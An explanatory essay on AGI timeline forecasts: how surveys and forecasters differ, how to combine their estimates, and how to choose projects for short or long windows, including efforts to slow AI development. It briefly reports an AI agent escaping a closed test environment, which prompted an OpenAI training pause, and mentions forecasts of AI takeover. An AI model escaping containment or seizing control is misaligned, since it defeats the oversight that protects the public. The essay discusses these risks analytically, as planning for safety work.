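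Crowd forecasts usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in early 2026. Prediction markets then had central estimates in the 2030s. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait had shrunk from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025.

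An asterisk in the table marks forecasts from before November 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Jurkovic | 13 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 | No slowdown |
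| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Plausible within 6–12 months | No quick action to prevent it |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Unspecified |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 | No slowdown |
| Tadepalli | 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Unlikely in 2027 | Unspecified |
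| OpenAI* | September 2026 | Automated researcher | Goal of March 2028 | OpenAI can make its systems safe enough |
| Arvind Narayanan* | July 2026 | AI suddenly puts everyone out of work | No laboratory milestone will cause this | Unspecified |
| Jack Clark* | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | No slowdown |
| FutureSearch* | April 2026 | Superhuman coder | 2031 | Allows for government intervention |
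| Metaculus* | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's criteria | About 2030 | None, so a slowdown counts |
| Prediction markets* | Early 2026 | AGI | 2030s | None, so a slowdown counts |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic* | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Unspecified |

Several of these forecasts are compatible. A person could agree with Tadepalli that superintelligence is unlikely in 2027 and with Patel that it will arrive by 2030. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree most clearly, but it is hard to tell by how much, because "unlikely" might mean 10% or 30%.

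### Surveys and panels

AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued without disruption. In the same survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

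Comparing medians exaggerates the disagreement. The researchers also gave a 10% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, with three more years of evidence and a somewhat easier milestone that excludes physical tasks. The disagreement is still large, but it is easier to understand than a 20-year gap between medians.

A newer round in 2024 had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these respondents answered when Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

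Forecasts from a panel surveyed repeatedly would go out of date less quickly than those from a single survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) who answer questions over three years. In early results, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast. The institute later corrected its report because one question had asked panellists to predict a future judgement about AI progress rather than to estimate how likely each outcome was.

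*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) addressed recursive self-improvement more directly. METR and the same institute asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. This would mean that effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024.

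| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats researchers at open-ended month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects, so much of their disagreement was about how capable AI would become. They disagreed far more about the consequences, including extreme events such as a COVID-level disaster or a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. This gap remained even when METR told participants to assume a tenfold acceleration. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by orders of magnitude.

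The threefold acceleration may already have begun. The growth rate of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 90% in 2024, and Anthropic's recent doubling on top of that brings the total to nearly a fourfold rise. But the index does not measure effective compute, Anthropic is only one company, and the pace would have to last for two years. Even so, both groups thought a threefold acceleration unlikely as recently as August 2025.

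Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets good at coding, then takes on parts of the research, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

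### Why the dates differ

The forecasts differ partly because people use the same words for different things. Clark writes that the world is in the early stages of the singularity, meaning a period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. That could be true today without a Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone who defines the singularity as runaway self-improvement could accept all of Clark's evidence and still think the singularity is years away.

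The wording of a question affects forecasts even when the same people answer. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for AI outperforming people at every task. An AI that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so differences in technology cannot explain most of that gap. Sarma and colleagues add that changing how a question presents a single milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

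The forecast date also depends on how researchers analyse the survey. Each respondent in the AI Impacts survey gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). If one person is sure that a milestone will arrive around 2030 and another is sure it will arrive around 2100, averaging their dates gives 2065, which both consider practically impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by the early 2030s and hardly any increase until the end of the century.

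Forecasters' different assumptions about a slowdown widen the gap between their published dates. A Metaculus forecaster who agreed with the AI Futures Project about the technology would still give a later date if they thought governments might intervene.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may partly explain why 20 of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Signatures are a weaker guide to typical opinion than surveys because people sign only if they agree. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It gives no date, and the number of signatures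 doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed.

Company researchers may expect faster progress because they have seen unreleased models, or because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join these companies. METR's report supports the first explanation, since its staff found much of their most persuasive evidence in data that Anthropic would not let them publish. But private information can't be the whole explanation, since Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

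Unequal access to the newest models could explain more of the gap between forecasts in future. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear opinion, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research internally without releasing them. Outsiders would then be basing their forecasts on older models than the ones doing the research.

Some forecasts are closer together because they borrow from the same sources, which can make a view look better supported than it is. The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's report. Jurkovic calls the same report substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and supports this with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI 2027 reaches the current speedup around March 2027. The AI Futures Project makes nearly the same comparison when it claims that reality is five months ahead of the scenario. Häggström was already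 shortening his timelines when the Christiano interview gave him another reason to do so. Each of them may be reasoning well, but a reader who treats their forecasts as independent will count METR's report several times.

### Who has been right so far?

AI has progressed faster over the past 18 months than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares outcomes with forecasts from several groups, including the LEAP panel, of which Todd is a member. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

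| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
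| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because he expected a big gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

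He also explains why his benchmark forecasts were too low. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores can rise on a test that models mostly fail. If scores grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

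Company leaders have instead predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent predictions as settled by September. Only one had come true: that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In two of the misses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

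Todd judges the leaders less harshly because he measures how late their predictions came true. Someone who read "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well. Amodei's prediction fits this rule fairly well at his own company, where Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code by May 2026. The ledger also contains the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most of what the same people expect.

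Greenblatt's record shows that a careful forecaster can be surprised in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for models to complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Instead, he found that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, which was about 50% faster than the historical rate but not a big jump. He then expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's report implies a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic by October.

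His forecast was off by less if his range described the average for the whole year. A speedup that grew from 1.1 in January to 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November would average about 1.4 over 2026. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough that the AI contribution could be 1.2, which is within his range.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has also been wrong in both directions. The scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The group first estimated that the real pace was 65% of the predicted one, and has since raised that estimate to about 75%. In December 2025, its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had, but nearly all the evidence over the following year pointed towards shorter timelines.

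None of these records directly tests a forecast of when AI research will be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no settled AGI forecasts to check calibration against. The evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on benchmarks rising slowly. It gives less reason to distrust people who expect slow effects outside AI companies, since most forecasters were right about GDP and employment.

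### Do people move too readily towards short timelines?

Tadepalli calls the changes in people's views "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people said METR's report made them feel physically ill. But OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google DeepMind's recovery are evidence for later dates, so anyone who moved their dates earlier because of METR's report should now move them somewhat later.

Mowshowitz thinks people made the opposite mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic had described their faster internal progress for months, and he thinks people should have believed much of what they said without waiting for METR. On this view, the jump in November was large because people had changed their views too little before.

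An unbiased forecaster can make a big move in one direction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, and a 4% chance that a report will find a speedup as large as the one METR found. Such a finding would raise the forecast to 60%. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower the forecast to about 18% if the report finds a smaller speedup, because 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 18.3% = 20%. The forecaster would make many small moves towards later dates and an occasional big one towards earlier dates.

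Repeated moves in the same direction are more suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should make it now. The AI Futures Project passes this test reasonably well, since its dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. But in surveys of AI researchers, the dates moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts describes the 2024 dates as sooner than expected again. This suggests that researchers as a group were changing their minds too slowly.

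Small communities can also stay alarmed without checking whether earlier alarms were right. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares talk of AGI being "just around the corner" to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine accepts that AI has advanced, but proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. AI capabilities already look very different from those of 2025. The proposal is still useful for anyone who now expects a SAR in 2027, because it makes them write down in advance what would count as being wrong.

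### Combining forecasts without double counting

Forecasts can be combined only if they describe the same event, so they need a common milestone, such as a SAR by the end of 2027, and a common assumption about slowdowns. On that basis, Jurkovic's median for superintelligence looks similar to the AI Futures Project's forecast, because a SAR should arrive some time before superintelligence. Clark's forecast is for a less demanding milestone, since an AI that can build its own successor might still do worse research than the best human team.

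Older forecasts are best used as a starting point. The people who made a Metaculus estimate in early 2026 had not seen METR's report, so their estimate is not evidence against it. An outsider can start with such an estimate, move it somewhat earlier because similar forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress, and then adjust for new evidence, counting each piece only once.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the starting chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. METR's report seems four times as likely if a SAR is that close as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9, a chance of 31%. If the outsider then reads that another forecaster found the report convincing and multiplies by four again, the chance rises to 64%. Multiplying a third time makes it 88%. The last two increases aren't justified, because they count the same report again.

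Evidence from elsewhere deserves its own adjustment. If the OpenAI survey seems half as likely when a SAR is close as when it isn't, the odds fall from 4:9 to 2:9, and the chance falls to 18%. Choosing these factors takes most of the effort, and people will disagree about them, but it is easier to argue about one factor than about a whole timeline.

A standard formula shows how little extra forecasters add when they share their evidence. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

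n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth less than 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but it must be high among people who all changed their dates in the same fortnight because of the same report.

The discount applies to sceptics as well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay together and both worked on the experiment with the two conference papers, so they and their experiment should not count as three independent sources of criticism. Tadepalli's argument about experiment compute uses Greenblatt's model, as do several of the estimates he disputes. If that model gives labour the wrong weight, the calculations on both sides are wrong.

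## How should a person weigh a window of months against a window of years?

Even a carefully combined forecast gives a spread of dates, and a project that suits one date can be useless at another. One way to choose is to calculate each project's expected value. The person lists how long the window for useful work might stay open and gives each length a probability, allowing for a deliberate slowdown, which most of the forecasts leave out. They then estimate what each project would achieve in each window, multiply by the probabilities and add up the results for each project.

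### An invented example

Suppose the window lasts 1, 3 or 10 years, and a person can choose one of three projects. The numbers measure how much good each project does, in any unit common to all three.

| Project | Time needed | 1-year window | 3-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six months | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Two years | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | Four years | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If the three windows have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, B is worth 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.6. The same sum for the other projects, and for two other sets of beliefs, gives:

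| Chance of 1, 3 and 10 years | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 3 | 3.6 | 3 | B |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.8 | A |
| 15%, 35%, 50% | 3 | 5.1 | 6 | C |

The choice depends on the probabilities, but a person doesn't need to know them exactly. B beats A whenever the chance of a one-year window is below 50%, and C beats B whenever a ten-year window is likelier than a three-year one. Someone whose estimate for a one-year window ranges from 20% to 45% can therefore choose B over A without narrowing it down. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using forecasts to set out scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around.

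The estimates of what each project achieves need at least as much care. The zeros in the table may be too low. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that even very incomplete research can direct later AI systems towards a problem, and that those systems could then continue the work. If C were worth 1 unit even when unfinished, its total under the first set of probabilities would rise from 3 to 3.75. That would put it ahead of B, provided B is something like a campaign for a law, which achieves nothing if it stops halfway.

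The table also lists the projects as alternatives, but someone who finishes A in six months can then start B. If the longer projects lose no value by starting later, doing A, then B, then C is worth 9.6 under the first set of probabilities, while the reverse order is worth 5.25. Doing A, then B, then C is also worth more under the third set, even though C is the best single project there. But many long projects lose value by starting later, particularly those that depend on years of growth.

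### Why the median date is not enough

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time to show what a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030, but he also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Under his forecast, the chance of arrival was 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A plan that works only if TED-AI arrives in the next term, the most likely one, would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of failing.

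The median also doesn't reflect how much is at stake in shorter or longer windows. Suppose the chances of the three windows in the example are 60%, 5% and 35%. The median window is one year, so someone planning for it would choose A, which is worth 3. But C is worth 4.2, because it achieves enough in the ten-year window to outweigh the 65% chance that it achieves nothing.

Ord made the opposite mistake. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time to write another, since a book needs about five years to have a real effect. But he put only a one-in-five chance on transformative AI arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. Transformative AI here means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific progress.

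This can be turned into a rule. A slow project is worth choosing over a quick one if it would do more good by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (chance that the window lasts long enough)

The factor for Ord's book is 1.25. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord said that a five-year project might lose half its value, which raises the factor to 2, but that some slow projects have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives.

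Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and both pieces came out before METR's report on Anthropic. Under the first set of probabilities in the example, only the ten-year window is long enough for a book, so the factor is 4. Someone who thinks the chance of that window is 10% needs a factor of 10, which rules out most slow projects but not all.

### Should work count for more if time is short?

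The same effort may have more effect in one window than in the other. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this difference leverage and recommends considering it alongside each window's probability.

Suppose A's work counts double in the one-year window. Its value under the first set of probabilities becomes 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, which is more than B's 3.6. Any multiplier above 1.5 would put A ahead of B. Under the third set, where long windows are more likely, A would need a multiplier of almost 8 to match C.

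The main argument for such a weight is that few people do work that produces results quickly. Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains this through diminishing returns in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Many people will get a chance to work on a danger that is decades away, but only people working now can address one that is close. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 years of work in all as on one that will receive 1,000.

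Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L):

value of S ÷ value of L = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be, and *r* is the total effort that people will put into the problem. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and their medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so by these estimates work for the early case is about three times as valuable, even though that case is much less likely.

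In a second model, work done today attracts more work later, which made work for the later case about one and a half times as valuable as work for the early case. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The individual estimates also varied so much that one person's numbers could favour work for the early case and another's could favour work for the later case. Estimates of the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30.

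The first model also gives weights for the invented example. If past work on the problem adds up to five years at today's pace, and the pace stays the same, the total will be 6, 8 or 15 years' worth when the one-, three- or ten-year window closes. Work then counts 2.5 times as much in the one-year window as in the ten-year window, and about 1.9 times as much in the three-year window. With the first set of probabilities, A is worth 5.7, B 5.4 and C 3. A wins only narrowly because work also counts for more in the three-year window, which raises B's value. If the field keeps growing, the ten-year total will be larger and the short windows should get more weight.

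It is unclear how neglected quick work is. Jurkovic wrote in November that most nontechnical people in AI safety were not doing anything likely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. In March, Ord had worried that people already working on AI risk might be betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it, while the rest of the world did too little to prepare for it. Both could be right if much of the field is working on projects that take two or three years, which Ord would consider short-term and Jurkovic would consider too slow.

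Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives several more reasons to favour short windows. The near future is easier to predict, and switching from short-term to long-term work is easier than the reverse. Someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely may also believe most of the danger lies in cases where AI arrives unusually soon.

### The case for longer windows

It may be hard to change much in a year. International agreements, for example, may need many steps in sequence. But the zeros in the table already account for projects that can't finish in time, so lowering the leverage of the one-year window for this reason would count it twice. The concern applies more to A, because a company that has already settled its plans for the year may ignore even finished work. In that case, A's 3 in the one-year window is too high.

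Early work can also compound. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compared direct research on a danger with work that improves the direction, skills or size of the whole effort. He thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. It is hard to tell far in advance which problems will matter, which Ord called nearsightedness, so direct research done decades early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He therefore recommended more work on growth and strategy over the following decade and more direct research after that.

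He was writing when the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. For someone facing a one-year window, the same argument leads to the opposite recommendation, because the problems are close enough to identify and new recruits have little time to do enough work to justify training them.

At realistic growth rates, AI safety could have far more resources in ten years than in one. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's funding and staff, at 10–25% a year. Over ten years, that rate would multiply the community's resources by 2.6 to 9.3. Growth can also reverse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* puts the growth of effective altruist funding at roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, and lists the FTX Foundation as an important funder. FTX, the cryptocurrency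 exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

Preventing an AI takeover may also be worth more in some windows than in others. A future without a takeover could still go badly, for example if a handful of people take power. Forethought's note on leverage compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. By Forethought's two estimates, a future without a takeover would be about 30% or 50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. A person would therefore have to cut takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good as a one-point cut in the 2035 case.

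Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this. It is less convinced that funders would, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. For work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover, it tentatively favours windows of more than ten years, but it says the ranking could easily have been different if it had made the estimates on another day.

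### Is a master's degree still worth it?

A 2026 post on the newsletter Multiplier shows how much the method of calculation can matter. In its example, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each year from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that.

If they plan for the median date, the end of 2033, the two options are equal: seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the impact with it. Under the post's full distribution of dates, getting the degree is very slightly better.

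The post then argues for measuring when people make the most important decisions about AI rather than when AI arrives, since some of those decisions will come later. Ryan Greenblatt endorsed a rough split, with 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Through 2036, the person without the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the person with it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

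Finally, the post adds leverage by counting work before 2029 three times. The score without the degree rises to 90, while the score with it stays at 63. The post says its multipliers could be totally wrong, since it adapted them from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But the exact multiplier matters less when the choice is this close. The degree was only three points ahead before this step, so any multiplier above 1.2 would reverse the result.

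### One person's choice and a community's portfolio

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later. If every project had to pass the first test, nobody would do B or C. It makes more sense to apply both tests to a community's work as a whole. Ord similarly argues in the interview with Wiblin that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timescale, while individuals specialise.

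Under the first set of probabilities, B is the best choice for one person. But if a hundred people all chose B, there would be a 40% chance that the window lasts one year and they achieve nothing. The hundredth person on B would also add much less than the first. If returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and the three kinds of work don't overlap, the community does best by dividing its people in proportion to the projects' values of 3, 3.6 and 3. That puts about 31 people on A, 38 on B and 31 on C.

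An individual therefore needs to know what others are already doing. Suppose 10 people work on A, 60 on B and 30 on C. In the same model, one more person adds 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 on A, but only 3.6 ÷ 60 = 0.06 on B. The newcomer should choose A, even though B would be better for someone starting alone. But if 50 newcomers all follow this advice at once, A becomes too crowded. Funders and career advisers can help prevent this because they see many people's choices.

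A community also shouldn't divide this year's work according to the probabilities, because it will have another chance to work on the later cases. Suppose 100 people think the window is equally likely to close after three years or after six. If they spend the first three years on the early case, it gets 300 person-years of work. If the window stays open, they can give the later case another 300. Splitting the first three years equally would leave the early case with only 150. The exception is work that takes more than three years, which somebody has to start now to finish in time.

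### Personal fit

The right choice also depends on who is making it. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A company employee may be able to finish A in six months because they already know whom to persuade, while a student might need most of that time to find out.

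In the example, under the first set of probabilities, a person who is 25% better at C than the table assumes gets 3.75 from it and should choose it over B. Under the second set, where a one-year window has a 60% chance, they would have to be 1.7 times as good at C as the table assumes to prefer it to A. If the ten-year window had only a 5% chance, they would have to be five times as good. Ord says it is not uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His timelines are long, so someone who expects AI sooner should use a lower figure.

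Delaney suggests aiming for roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, but calls this very simplistic. In the example, the 30th percentile is one year under the first set of probabilities, so everyone who follows the rule would choose A, including the person who is much better at C.

Fear of looking foolish can distort the choice in either direction. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that this fear would put people off preparing for early AI, because decades of such work would probably look wasted afterwards. By 2026, Ord was worried that people would avoid long projects because they imagined regretting years of work that AI had made obsolete. In the example, choosing C under the third set of probabilities carries a 50% chance of achieving nothing, but C is still the best choice.

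## Which projects can pay off within a year?

In a November 2026 post, Jurkovic argues that the most promising projects are those that could slow AI development down. Without a slowdown, he expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027, and superintelligence to follow perhaps in early 2028. The leading company may fail to align its systems, meaning to give them the goals it intended, while research is speeding up that much. In many of the cases where it fails, he thinks, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. (Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it.)

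He recommends three kinds of advocacy, mainly for nontechnical people, and three kinds of technical work. The steps, times and likely failures in the table are rough estimates that don't come from him.

| Project | Steps and time | Skills | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy aimed at AI companies | Draft a specific limit (1 month), win over senior staff (2–4 months), company adopts it (weeks) | Knowing how the companies work and whom to persuade | Companies endorse the idea but set no binding limit |
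| Lobbying in California | Draft a text and find a sponsor (1–2 months), brief legislators (3–4 months), urgent vote or executive order (1–3 months) | Legal drafting, coalition building | The law takes effect too late |
| Federal lobbying | Prepare a text and sponsors (2–3 months), wait for a serious incident, pass the law (weeks to months) | Contacts in Congress, legal drafting | No such incident happens |
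| Outside measurement | Negotiate access (1–3 months), measure (3 months), publish (weeks) | Statistics, machine learning, handling secrets | The company withholds the key data |
| Evidence of misbehaviour | Company detects and discloses it (up to 3 months), outsiders investigate (1 month), officials respond (1–3 months) | Analysing agents' logs, investigation | The company discloses it late |
| Alignment of the first automated researchers | Develop a method (2–4 months), test it (1–2 months), company uses it on its next model (2–4 months) | Machine-learning research | The method fails on full-sized models |

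One objection is that the plan depends on a date that keeps moving. In an earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic expected AGI in 2027. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029 because his predictions for 2025 had been somewhat too bullish. Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, he moved it back to around the end of 2027. Someone who had chosen work to suit the February date would have had less than a year before it changed.

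Other informed people still expect later dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If Erdil is right, someone who works only on an emergency pause in 2027 will probably have had more time. But the two agreed that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

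### Persuading the companies

OpenAI has shown that a company can pause training quickly when it wants to. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It also paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment. The company said this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

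Both pauses were short, and OpenAI could resume when it chose. A pause long enough for Jurkovic's purpose would probably have to include OpenAI's rivals, because the leading American companies are so closely matched.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that they did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

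They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed the week before. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token on average, so a better model has a lower loss. At a loss of 2, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and at 1.9, among 6.7. A company could commit not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers this to a limit on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

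Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and agreeing that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must not happen. But companies measure this loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game and expects a limit on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious weakness, because a limit on loss might have missed most of the speedup that came with reasoning models.

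Outsiders could help fill these gaps. Kaplan says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures, and nobody has yet specified the first limit, the checker or the penalty. A small group that knows the companies could draft all three within a month.

The bigger risk is that companies discuss pacing indefinitely. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find pacing difficult and that agreement among all developers will be even harder. Brockman's record is mixed. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists him among the main donors to a political fund that started in 2025 with over $100 million to discourage AI regulation. He may have changed his mind since. Public pressure can also lead a company to work on looking responsible,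 so advocates should ask for something they can check, such as a published limit and the date it takes effect.

### A law in California

California bills usually take effect the following January, so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, which is too late for Jurkovic's purpose. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the faster routes: an urgency clause (which needs a two-thirds vote), a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers.

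California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but sets no standard that a model must meet before release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly.

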